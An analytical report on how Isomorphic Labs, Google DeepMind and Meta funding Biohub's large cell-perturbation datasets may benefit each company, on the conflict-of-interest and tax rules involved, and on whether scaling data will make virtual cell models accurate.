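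Better knowledge of targets could also change how Isomorphic makes money. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to about $3 billion. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million of that up front, and the rest depends on results. In deals like these, the drug company often provides the target and pays a specialist to find the molecule. Isomorphic also has its own programmes in cancer and immune disease, where it would keep more of the profit but has to choose the targets itself. The first large dataset from Biohub's Billion Cells Project covers T cells, which are central to many immune diseases, so more data of that kind would be directly relevant to Isomorphic's immune disease programmes.

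#### The collaboration with MSD

On 19 November 2026, two days after the funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a "strategic research collaboration" with MSD. MSD is a trade name of Merck & Co., the American drug company that paid for public gene sequences in the 1990s. Merck is not among the companies funding Biohub's data.

If Isomorphic may use unreleased Biohub data in joint projects during the exclusive year, its partners could benefit from the head start without paying Biohub. Biohub could forbid this in its contract, or allow partners to see a finished molecule but not the data behind it. A drug company deciding whether to fund Biohub directly would want to know whether Isomorphic's partners get this access, since working with Isomorphic might give it some of the same advantage.

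#### What a year is worth to a drug programme

Suppose Isomorphic receives a dataset in October 2027 and learns from it that blocking a certain gene calms inflamed T cells. It might spend six months confirming the result and another three years designing a molecule and testing it in animals. Human trials could start in 2031, and the drug might reach patients in the late 2030s. A rival that first saw the data in October 2028 would start this work a year later.

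How much that year is worth depends on how many programmes it helps. If being first to market earns an extra $1 billion ten years after the company picks the target, and one target in 20 leads to an approved drug, the lead is worth an average of $50 million per target. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about $19 million today. If Isomorphic is paying $100 million, it would need about five such programmes to recover its money from the lead alone. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the lead could pay for itself if the data produce several new targets, and probably won't if they produce only one.

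Isomorphic is also the only one of the three funders whose main business is designing drugs. No large drug company has early access, so for now Isomorphic would be ahead of all of them.

A year may not matter much, because drug development takes so long that a rival has many chances to catch up, and the first drug of its kind is often not the most successful. Lipitor was the fifth statin on the American market and became the best-selling. Competitors might also find the same targets without Biohub's data. For example, genetic studies had linked variants of TYK2, the target of deucravacitinib, to psoriasis long before regulators approved the drug in 2022.

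Isomorphic may also have more urgent problems than a shortage of targets. It is still preparing its first clinical trials, and a good result in patients would probably help the company more than another promising gene. In its November announcement, the company listed facilities for clinical development among the uses of the new money, along with models and biology.

The payment is also small for Isomorphic. If the three companies split the $300 million equally, its share would be about 4% of the $2.7 billion it had raised by October, before the latest round. That is a reasonable amount to spend on data that could improve every later programme, even if the year of exclusive access is worth little.

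### Google DeepMind

In July 2025, before the agreement, Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had long dreamed of building a virtual cell, a model of a whole cell. He said he would probably start with yeast, a single-celled organism much simpler than a human. He described working up from the shape of one protein to pairs of interacting molecules, then to whole chains of interactions, and finally to the cell. He has also predicted that AI could eventually end disease (Mink, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $500M AI biology swing*), which is close to Biohub's own long-term aim.

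Google's existing models cover parts of this progression.

| Model | Released | What a researcher enters | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules | How they fit together |
| AlphaGenome | 2025 | Up to a million letters of DNA | How active the genes are in many kinds of cell, among other properties |
| C2S-Scale | 2025 | A cell's genes, ranked by activity | The type of cell and how it may respond to a drug, among other things |

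AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2026, is the clearest example of why the company would want perturbation data. A researcher can change one letter of a DNA sequence and see whether the model's prediction changes. In one test, the model correctly predicted that mutations found in some leukaemia patients would switch on a nearby cancer gene, TAL1.

But Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome mostly on cells that nobody had deliberately changed, and most drugs don't alter DNA. For example, a drug that blocks a protein controlling 200 genes might make those genes much less active without changing their DNA. AlphaGenome receives only the DNA, so it would make the same prediction with or without the drug. To learn the drug's effect, a model needs perturbation data.

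C2S-Scale comes closer to a virtual cell. Google built it with Yale University on top of Gemma, its family of open language models. The researchers turned each cell into a "sentence" of gene names, with the most active gene first, so that a language model could read it. They trained the model on data from more than 50 million human and mouse cells, including data from CELLxGENE, the public collection that Biohub runs. Google was therefore already using Biohub's data for free before Google DeepMind agreed to help pay for more.

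In October 2025, Google reported a test of the largest version. Tumour cells often escape the immune system because they display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells check. The researchers wanted a drug that increased this display only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model assessed more than 4,000 drugs and identified silmitasertib, which had not previously been reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, silmitasertib and a low dose of interferon together increased the display by about 50%.

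One confirmed prediction is impressive, but it isn't enough to show how often the model is wrong. Google would need to test hundreds of predictions across different cells and drugs. Biohub's planned drug experiments would provide many more examples for training, and Google DeepMind could set some aside to check the model's predictions. Running such experiments alone would be expensive for a company, particularly if it needed living cells from many donors.

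#### How its interest differs from Isomorphic's

Isomorphic earns money from drugs and from helping other companies discover them. Google DeepMind is a research laboratory inside a company that sells advertising, cloud computing and AI models. A dataset could be valuable to Google DeepMind without leading to a drug, because the first accurate virtual cell would bring scientific prestige, attract researchers and perhaps become a tool for Google's other AI models. AlphaFold2 brought its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, although Google DeepMind gave away the code and predicted structures.

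Google DeepMind and Isomorphic would therefore want somewhat different experiments. Google DeepMind needs data on many kinds of cells and many kinds of changes to them, because a general model has to work on cells that weren't in its training data. Isomorphic would get more from detailed data on a few diseases, including data on patients' cells and on molecules that resemble its own drug candidates. For example, Google DeepMind might want tests of 50 drugs on each of 200 cell types, while Isomorphic might prefer tests of 10,000 drugs on one type of diseased cell.

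The exclusive year is also less useful to a laboratory that wants to publish. Isomorphic can act on a result without publishing it. But journals usually expect researchers to share the data behind a paper, so if Google DeepMind trains a model on unreleased Biohub data, it may have to wait for the public release before other scientists can check its work. It would still have a year to build and test the model, and could publish on the day the data came out.

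Google DeepMind and Isomorphic often work together. In July 2026, they published a joint statement on using AI models to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats (Google DeepMind, 2026). They also developed AlphaFold 3 together. Google DeepMind offered it free to academics for non-commercial use, while Isomorphic applied it to drug design. They could divide the work on Biohub's data in a similar way, with Google DeepMind training a general cell model and Isomorphic using it to choose drug targets.

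If so, Alphabet would benefit twice from the same data and would care little which company paid. Isomorphic's outside investors would care, because they would want Isomorphic to pay only for what it uses, or to get the resulting model on good terms.

### Meta

Meta once had a team that could have made good use of Biohub's data. Rives, now Biohub's head of science, worked there on protein language models. A protein is a chain of building blocks that biologists write as letters. The team hid some of the letters in millions of known proteins and trained a model to fill them in. To do this accurately, the model had to learn which parts of a protein tend to change together. Those parts often touch when the chain folds, so the model could help predict a protein's shape without being given the rules of folding.

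In November 2022 the team published predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins, mostly from little-known microbes. The following spring, Meta disbanded the team of about a dozen people. The *Financial Times* reported the closure that August and linked it to Meta's shift from basic science towards AI products that could make money.

Rives and several colleagues then started EvolutionaryScale. In June 2024 the company announced $142 million in funding and a new model, ESM3. The researchers had used it to design a glowing protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Rives said in Gil and Guo's podcast interview *Biohub* (2026) that Zuckerberg and Chan's plan to combine advanced AI with advanced laboratory biology persuaded him to move to Biohub in 2025.

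The team continued its work at Biohub. In May 2026 it released a new protein language model, a structure prediction model and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins, with predicted structures for 1.1 billion of them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). That is nearly twice as many structures as the Meta team had published.

The new models can also design proteins. In one experiment, the researchers generated hundreds of thousands of designs on a computer, made 96 of them in the laboratory and found some that bound their targets about as tightly as a drug needs to. Reuters reported that proteins designed for cancer and immune targets reactivated immune cells in laboratory tests. Biohub offers the models on its website, with computing credits for researchers, and through other companies' platforms, including one from Amazon.

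Meta therefore stopped paying for this research in 2023, and three years later agreed to help fund the charity that now employs the research team's former leader. The Chinese news report *Biohub牵头打造AI制药数据基建，规模增至18亿美元* (杨, 2026) also describes Meta as both a funder of Biohub and a source of some of its technology and people.

#### What Meta could use

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in June that health would be the main thing that set the company's next models apart, as reported in The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). He meant consumer health, which he expected to reach billions of people through Meta's apps. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash needs reliable medical advice, and a prediction of which genes are active in their T cells would be little help. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, from July, describes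 a general model for tasks such as coding and operating a computer, and it's hard to see how cell measurements would improve it much.

Cell data could still help research on AI methods. They differ greatly from text and images, so a technique that works on all three may be more broadly useful. But Meta can benefit from its year of exclusive access only if somebody there studies the data during that year. It would need to rebuild a biology team like the one it closed or assign other researchers to the work.

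Meta has paid for scientific data outside its own business before. In May 2025, it and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a dataset of more than 100 million molecular simulations that anyone could download immediately. Chemistry has some use at Meta. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on the company's website, Zuckerberg writes that its researchers are designing new crystals for augmented reality glasses. No Meta product has a comparable connection to human cells.

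The same essay suggests that part of what Meta gains is reputation. Zuckerberg lists "specific ways Meta is building personal superintelligence" and includes Biohub's open models of cells and proteins. He does say that he started this work with Chan, but a reader could easily conclude that the models came from Meta. If the company wants credit for helping to cure disease, a large payment to Biohub gives it a better claim.

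Meta also promotes its own AI models through medical research. In October it announced $2 million in grants for five American universities whose researchers use its models, for example to identify the risk of heart failure early. In November it described other medical projects that had adapted its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If the three companies split the $300 million equally, Meta's share would be 50 times the universities' total, but it would do less to promote Meta's models because scientists can train any company's models, including Google's, on Biohub's data. Meta is also less firmly committed to open models than it once was. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta said it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

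The funding might also help the companies recruit, because some AI researchers would like their work to help cure disease. But researchers who care most about biology can join Biohub, which has laboratories as well as computers. Rives has made that case for Biohub. The money might even help Biohub compete with Meta for the same people.

None of these benefits looks worth $100 million as an ordinary business purchase. Meta may be paying much less than that, since the split of the $300 million isn't public, or it may have plans for biology that it hasn't announced. It may also be paying mainly because Zuckerberg thinks the project is important. When he was asked in the podcast interview whether Biohub's work had changed how he thought about AI at Meta, he said he had a similar philosophy for both, which was to put technology in the hands of individuals.

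### Zuckerberg's two roles

According to Meta's 2025 filings, Zuckerberg held about 13% of its shares but controlled the company with about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If Meta pays Biohub $100 million, Meta's other shareholders cover about $87 million of it. If Zuckerberg had donated the same amount himself, he would have paid all of it, before any tax savings.

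Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that Zuckerberg and Chan had pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares over their lifetimes, primarily through Biohub. Zuckerberg is therefore unlikely to need Meta's money to keep Biohub going. The pledge also makes Biohub's future budget depend heavily on Meta's share price, so the charity has a financial interest in the company's success.

Meta's chief executive co-founded Biohub, and this conflict of interest could hurt either side. Meta might pay too much because he cares about the charity, which would hurt its shareholders. Or Biohub might give Meta too good a deal, which would hurt the public it exists to serve. Different rules cover the two risks. The conflict alone doesn't show that either has happened.

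#### Rules for Meta

American securities rules require a listed company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a close relative of either has a direct or indirect "material interest". Meta's payment is presumably far above the threshold. It's less clear whether Zuckerberg's interest is material in the legal sense, because he can't take profits out of Biohub. If Meta decides that it is, the payment should appear, probably in April 2027, in the proxy statement it sends shareholders before its annual meeting.

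Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review transactions that fall under this disclosure rule. Their approval would matter more than usual at Meta because the other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg.

Courts have generally given companies a lot of freedom to support charities, even ones close to their chief executives. In 1989 Occidental Petroleum agreed to spend more than $50 million on a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Shareholders sued, but a committee of independent directors had approved the plan. In 1991 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a settlement that left the museum in place and limited what Occidental could spend on it. Meta's payment should be easier to defend, because Meta gets early access to data in return and the money funds biology data rather than a display of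 its chief executive's possessions.

#### Rules for Biohub

Because Biohub is a charity, any benefit it gives a private company, including Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, must be incidental to its public purpose. Biohub can argue that the companies' early access is a small concession in return for data that everyone will eventually be able to use. That argument holds only if Biohub releases the data publicly and does not choose experiments mainly to suit its funders.

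The length of the delay may matter too. In a 1976 ruling, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepted that research a charity carries out for a commercial sponsor is in the public interest if the charity publishes the results promptly. The charity could delay publication for as long as the sponsor reasonably needed to secure its patent rights, but not for much longer. A company can often file a first patent application within a few months of a discovery, so a year is not obviously within this limit. But a company may need most of the year to find anything worth patenting in such a large dataset. Even if the IRS objected, it might only tax Biohub's income from the contract and leave its charitable status alone.

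Meta faces stricter rules because of its connection to Zuckerberg. Biohub describes itself as a 501(c)(3) medical research organisation. Tax law treats such organisations as public charities if they work with a hospital and meet certain other conditions, even when one family provides most of their money. Without that status, Biohub would probably be a private foundation. The law bans most business deals between a private foundation and its major donors, even at a fair price, but allows a public charity to make such deals as long as it doesn't give an insider more than it gets back.

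Zuckerberg almost certainly counts as an insider, because he co-founded Biohub and is one of its largest donors. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also remains closely involved, and Zuckerberg and Chan wrote that it would provide "infrastructure and support" for their projects. By law, the insider rules also cover any company in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes, so Meta would count too. Alphabet's two companies would not, unless they have undisclosed ties to Biohub.

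For example, if Meta paid $100 million for early access and other rights worth $150 million, it would have to return the extra $50 million with interest and pay a 25% tax on that $50 million, or $12.5 million. If it didn't correct the deal in time, it would owe a further tax of 200%. Overpaying would not break this rule, because the charity would receive more than it gave.

A year of access to data that don't exist yet is hard to price. The best comparison is what Google DeepMind and Isomorphic agreed to pay, since they have no known reason to do Zuckerberg a favour. If all three companies pay similar amounts for the same access, Meta probably isn't getting a special deal, but Biohub would need a good explanation if Meta is paying far less. The undisclosed split of the $300 million therefore also matters for judging the conflict of interest.

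Biohub also has a practical reason to treat Meta like everyone else. Chan said in Gil and Guo's interview that being a neutral nonprofit helped bring more people into the work. Biohub needs universities, government laboratories and Meta's competitors to trust it with their data. Google would have little reason to keep paying if it thought Meta was getting better access.

#### Gift or contract

Tax law gives Meta and Alphabet a reason to avoid calling their payments gifts. Since January 2026, American companies have been able to deduct only the part of their charitable donations that exceeds 1% of their taxable income. A company with $50 billion of taxable income therefore gets no deduction for its first $500 million of donations. It can normally deduct the whole cost of a research contract, provided it expects something of similar value in return. Early access to data could help show that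 Meta and Alphabet expect such a return.

The choice between a gift and a research contract also affects what the public will learn. A gift from Meta could appear as an anonymous contribution in Biohub's public tax return. If Meta signed a research contract, Biohub might have to name Meta and state the amount in the return's section on large business deals with insiders and the companies they control. A return for the 2026 calendar year would be due in May 2027, although charities can get an extension until November. If Meta makes its first payment in 2027, the details may not appear until 2028.

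## Whether more data will make cell models accurate

More data will probably improve cell models, but nobody has shown that it will make them accurate within five years. The evidence so far suggests that models need data on more kinds of cells and changes, and that extra cells of a familiar kind help much less. The best entries in a 2026 contest still relied heavily on results that researchers had measured in other cells.

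Rives told Reuters in October that he expects accurate predictive models within five years, or by about October 2031, as KSL reported. In April he had told Axios that nobody yet knew "what the slope of the scaling law is" for cells, which determines how much accuracy the companies' $300 million will buy. The initiative's first dataset is due around October 2027, so Rives made his forecast about a year before he could use that data to estimate the slope.

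### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grow. In its simplest form:

error = floor + B / D^β

D is the amount of data, B is a constant, and β is the slope. The floor is the error that remains no matter how much data the model gets, for example because the measurements contain random noise.

| Slope (β) | Error above the floor left after 10 times more data | Left after 1,000 times more data | Extra data needed to halve it |
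|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (steep) | 32% | 3% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 10 times |
| 0.1 (shallow) | 79% | 50% | About 1,000 times |

At today's prices, $300 million would buy data on a few billion cells, roughly ten times as many as Rives says exist now. That much data would remove about two-thirds of the avoidable error if the slope is 0.5, but only a fifth if it is 0.1. At the lower slope, even data on a trillion cells would leave almost half of the avoidable error.

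Axios paraphrased Rives as saying that a model's predictions become exponentially more useful as the data grow. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in data removes less error than the one before, but usefulness can still rise quickly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drugs have a desired effect and a laboratory can test only 100. If it picks at random, it will find about one that works. If ten of a model's top 100 picks work, 90% of its picks are wrong, but the laboratory still finds ten times as many effective drugs.

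### A measured slope, for undisturbed cells

Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, measured a slope for cells that nobody had deliberately changed. They gave a model a series of cells of one type and trained it to predict the next cell's gene activity, in a compressed form. They varied the amount of data and the size of the model separately, and fitted this formula:

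error = 2.90 + 20,500 / N^0.81 + 4,280 / D^0.57

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of cells. The data slope of 0.57 is steep, so going from 100 million to a billion cells cuts the formula's last term by almost three-quarters, from 0.118 to 0.032. The formula also predicted the error of four further training runs to within 0.5%.

The middle term explains why some researchers have found that extra data stop helping. For the smallest model tested, with 1.3 million parameters, it equals about 0.23, so the error can't fall below 3.13 however many cells the model is trained on. A researcher who added data without enlarging the model could wrongly conclude that data no longer matter.

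But this slope may be a poor guide to how well a model will predict the effect of a drug. Sharipov and colleagues also tracked the error on untreated cells from a perturbation benchmark, the kind of data on which they eventually want to predict responses. That error fell early in training and then rose above its starting level, while the error on the main dataset kept falling. The count D also includes repeats. The training pool held about 160 million cells, so the run with a billion used each cell about six times on average.

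Rives needs the slope for perturbation prediction, and no one seems to have measured it with data and model size varied separately.

### How researchers test a cell model

To test a model, researchers train it on some of their measurements and check its predictions against the rest. They might train it on the effects of switching off 150 genes in stem cells, then have it predict the effect of switching off another gene in the same cells. Predicting the effect in another type of cell is harder if the training data only includes undisturbed cells of that type. But such a prediction is closer to what a drug company needs, because many diseased cells don't survive long enough in a dish for large experiments.

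The error means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. The easiest baseline to beat is "no change", which predicts that edited cells look like untouched ones. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used this baseline, among others, and the deep-learning model GEARS beat it. A tougher baseline predicts the average change across all the edits in the training data. Its prediction is the same whichever gene is edited, but it does well because many edits stress cells and so cause some of the same changes.

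### Simple baselines against deep learning

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which their developers had first trained on large general collections of cells, in some cases millions.

One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A doubles the activity of gene C and activating gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

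A good model should do best where the sum is wrong, for example where A and B together multiply C's activity by 20. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found about 5,000 such cases in the data, including some where the joint effect was weaker than expected. No model identified them better than the "no change" baseline.

They also tested some of the models on edits to single genes that had not been edited in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat predicting the average change or using a simple linear model. A linear model trained on perturbation experiments in another cell line consistently did best, while pretraining on collections of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This result supports Biohub's plan to spend much of its effort on perturbation data, although it is discouraging about the models that existed at the time.

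The comparison used only four datasets, mostly from cancer cells, and did not remove edits that had failed to affect their target. But other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. They work at Pfizer, which would benefit from a model that worked. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

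Some researchers have replied that the choice of score hides what the models can do. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer benchmarks with scores on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But in July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that, on four datasets, a method without a neural network did at least as well as deep models at predicting how an unseen group of cells reacts to a known stimulus.

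### Scores that can mislead

Suppose that blocking a gene lowers the activity of 20 other genes by one unit each and leaves 9,980 unchanged. The "no change" baseline misses all 20 changes, but its average error is only 0.002 units per gene. A biologist would much prefer a model that predicts all 20 changes exactly and is off by 0.01 units on every other gene, but that model's average error is about 0.01 units, five times the baseline's.

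Arc Institute used three scores in its first Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest held in 2025, partly to avoid depending on a single score.

| Score | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | The average gap between predicted and measured activity, over all genes | Most genes barely change, so predicting the average does well |
| Differential expression score | Whether the model picks out the genes that really rose or fell | A model can gain by listing genes that change after almost any edit |
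| Perturbation discrimination score | Whether each prediction is closer to its own measured result than to the results of other edits | Exaggerating every predicted change can raise the score |

The organisers measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after turning down 300 genes, one at a time. BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported that contestants received the results for 150 genes, and that the organisers used another 50 for the public leaderboard and 100 for the final test. More than 300 teams submitted final entries.

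Almost all the models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025). The rules did not penalise teams for falling below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. Some contestants found that transforming the numbers could raise their scores. Random data transformed this way sometimes beat the top models, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025).

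The winner, a team from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training experiments. The team found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines. A regression model first described in 1970 finished 15th, according to *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) by Turbine, the company that entered it. Turbine's account is therefore not neutral, but its conclusion is fairly balanced. It found that, with relevant data, some predictions came close to the accuracy of repeating the experiment, but that predicting across different kinds of experiment remained unsolved.

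The contest showed real progress on telling edits apart and finding the genes that change. But its scores were so easy to exploit that they couldn't show how close anyone was to an accurate virtual cell.

### The best results of 2026

Arc made the second contest harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a test on six human cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Contestants saw each line only in its undisturbed state and had to predict what would happen when researchers reduced the activity of particular genes. They could train on any other data, public or private. Arc also replaced the first contest's three scores with a combination of six.

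Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and Xaira came third with 0.3263, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Each score combines different measures, so Illumina's doesn't mean that 44% of its predictions were right. The scores also can't be compared with those from 2025.

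The top five teams all started from experimental data. Researchers had already published the effects of switching down 277 of the test's 300 genes in K562, a widely used line of leukaemia cells, and data from two other lines covered 298. The teams took the measured effect of switching down each gene in such cells and adjusted it for the new cells. Even Xaira, which had a large foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with earlier measurements.

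This method works because cells have a lot in common, but it misses how they differ. Arc compared the predicted effects of the same edit in different cell lines. For the ten best models on the leaderboard data, the predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical. The effects measured in experiments had a similarity of 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that models don't yet add much to what a researcher could learn by looking up the measurement in another cell line.

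The models also predicted too many changes. In the leaderboard experiments, an edit typically changed 22 to 44 genes measurably, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included every measured change, more than nine in ten would not match one. Some of these may be real changes too small for the experiment to detect, but probably not most. Accuracy also dropped in a line of brain tumour cells, where edits changed about 100 genes, three or four times as many as in the other two final lines.

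#### What Illumina's win says about data

Illumina (2026) credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Illumina sells the machines that produce such data, so it has a commercial reason to say this. But its lead over second place was more than five times the gap between second and seventh. This lead is some of the best evidence that a large, varied set of perturbation data helps, though Illumina's statistical methods may explain part of it.

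FlowState's result suggests that much of the value is in existing data. Its two members ran no experiments. They cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies, covering 86 kinds of cell or condition, and still finished ahead of an entry that used Xaira's private data. Biohub's work on common standards could therefore improve models before the initiative measures any new cells.

### More cells or more kinds of cells

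A model would learn far less from a billion cells produced by repeating one experiment a thousand times than from a billion cells produced by a thousand different experiments, even though both datasets would count equally in a simple scaling law.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that variety matters more than the number of cells. In their review of this debate, Sharipov and colleagues describe three:

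- DenAdel and colleagues trained 400 models on samples from 22.2 million cells. The models stopped improving after a fraction of the data that developers now commonly use.
- Dibaeinia and colleagues kept the number of cells the same and varied how many kinds of cell they came from. Models predicted an edit much better if they had seen it in many kinds of cell. The number of cells alone mattered little.
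- The developers of X-Cell, Xaira's model, found that its ability to predict changed genes levelled off at about 1.6 billion parameters, although they went up to 3.1 billion. They blamed a lack of variety, since their data covered only about 10,700 combinations of an edit and a kind of cell.

Sharipov and colleagues object that none of the three studies varied data and model size separately, so none can show which was the limit. They accept that a lack of variety in the data could still limit how well models predict perturbations, even if a general scaling law holds.

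Other work suggests that bigger models are not enough. *SCALE* (2026) tested versions of one model with 184 million and 280 million parameters on a large set of drug experiments, and the bigger version did no better. *PerturbDiff* (2026) found that larger models and more computing did not steadily improve predictions. By contrast, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reported steady gains from larger versions of Geneformer, but these were on the model's general training task.

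Existing perturbation data have little variety. *CytoWave* (2026) used training collections that range from a few thousand cells to millions, but many come from the same few cancer lines, including the leukaemia line K562. A model trained mainly on such data is unlikely to learn why a neuron responds differently from a leukaemia cell.

Biohub can choose its experiments to fix this. At 400 cells for each combination of an edit and a kind of cell, 3 billion cells would cover 7.5 million combinations, about 700 times as many as X-Cell had. That is enough to switch off each of 20,000 genes in 375 kinds of cell. Measuring ten times as many cells per combination would cut the random noise in each average by about two-thirds, but Biohub could then cover only 37 kinds of cell and would have to guess what happens in the other 338.

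Biohub already plans to cover many more cell types and conditions. This would make predictions more accurate even if AI methods hardly improve, mainly because researchers interested in a rare cell would more often find a measurement from a similar one, so models would have to extrapolate less.

### How far the protein comparison goes

Supporters of virtual cells often point to AlphaFold2, which learned to predict protein structures from a public archive. According to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, Arc Institute modelled its contest on CASP, the protein-structure competition. The institute hopes for an "AlphaFold moment" in cell modelling. Rives drew the comparison more cautiously, telling Axios that the advances with proteins "came through decades of investment".

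Proteins are easier to model than cells. The order of a protein's building blocks largely determines its shape, and two laboratories that study the same protein usually find nearly the same structure. Most proteins have a fairly stable structure that a model can try to predict, though some are floppy or change shape when they bind something.

A cell's response to a drug depends on the type of cell, the dose, the time since the drug arrived and the neighbouring cells. Testing one drug in 200 kinds of cell, at five doses and five times, gives 5,000 responses. A model trained on a cell's response after 24 hours may be wrong about its response after one hour. Batch effects between laboratories also make it harder to tell whether an error comes from the model or the experiment.

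Besides the known structures, AlphaFold2 had the advantage of vast numbers of related protein sequences from different species. Parts of a protein that change together across species give a clue to its shape, which Meta's protein team also used. Evolution had already produced this variation, which took the place of many experiments. Natural genetic differences between people may give some similar clues about cells, but nothing comparable shows how a cell reacts to a new drug.

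The history of protein prediction also suggests that cell models could improve suddenly despite today's poor results. Progress was slow for long stretches after CASP began in 1994, and a contestant in 2014 would have had little reason to expect AlphaFold2 to largely solve the problem in 2020.

But that jump in accuracy came mostly from a better method. Accuracy rose greatly between AlphaFold's first CASP entry in 2018 and AlphaFold2's two years later, while the public archive grew only modestly. The data were necessary but for years were not enough. Biohub could likewise produce an excellent dataset by 2031 and still have to wait for someone to work out how to use it.

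### The five-year forecast and the first dataset

Whether Rives is right depends on what he means by "accurate", and Biohub has not published a threshold. In Biohub's announcement, the NIH's Nicole Kleinstreuer described the goal as models that can predict "how any cell responds to an intervention". That seems unlikely by 2031, given that the best models of 2026 can barely predict how one cell line will differ from another. It is much more plausible that models will predict the effect of switching off a gene in common human cells about as well as repeating the experiment would, because Biohub could measure most of those cells or close relatives of them.

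朱 also warned that larger datasets don't necessarily bring better predictions. Researchers could run four tests with Biohub's first dataset to find out whether they do.

The most direct test is to measure the slope. Researchers could train models on a tenth of the dataset and then on all of it, adjusting the model's size each time, and test both on cell types left out of training. If the error above the floor falls from 40 units to 20, the slope is 0.3, and a further thousandfold increase in data would reduce that error to 2.5. If it falls only from 40 to 36, the slope is about 0.05, and the same increase would reduce it only to 26, which would make it hard to justify paying for trillions of cells of the same sort.

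They should also test how much variety matters by training one model on 10 million cells from ten cell types and another on 10 million cells from 100. If the second is much better, Biohub should spend the later money on new cell types and conditions.

A model should also have to beat a prediction copied from the measured effect of the same edit in the most similar cell. This is a much harder baseline than the average change, and it tests whether the model has learned what makes a cell type different. In Arc's terms, the predicted similarity between cell lines would have to fall towards the real 0.55 because the model predicted the right differences, since adding random noise could also bring it down to 0.55.

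Finally, Biohub should repeat some of the experiments in a second laboratory. The gap between the two sets of results would show how accurate any model could reasonably be. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a mediocre score means the model is poor or the measurements are noisy.

If company money helps pay for the dataset, the exclusive year would delay outside checks until about October 2028. Biohub could avoid this delay by releasing a small test set early, or by running the four tests on government-funded data, which will have no such restriction.
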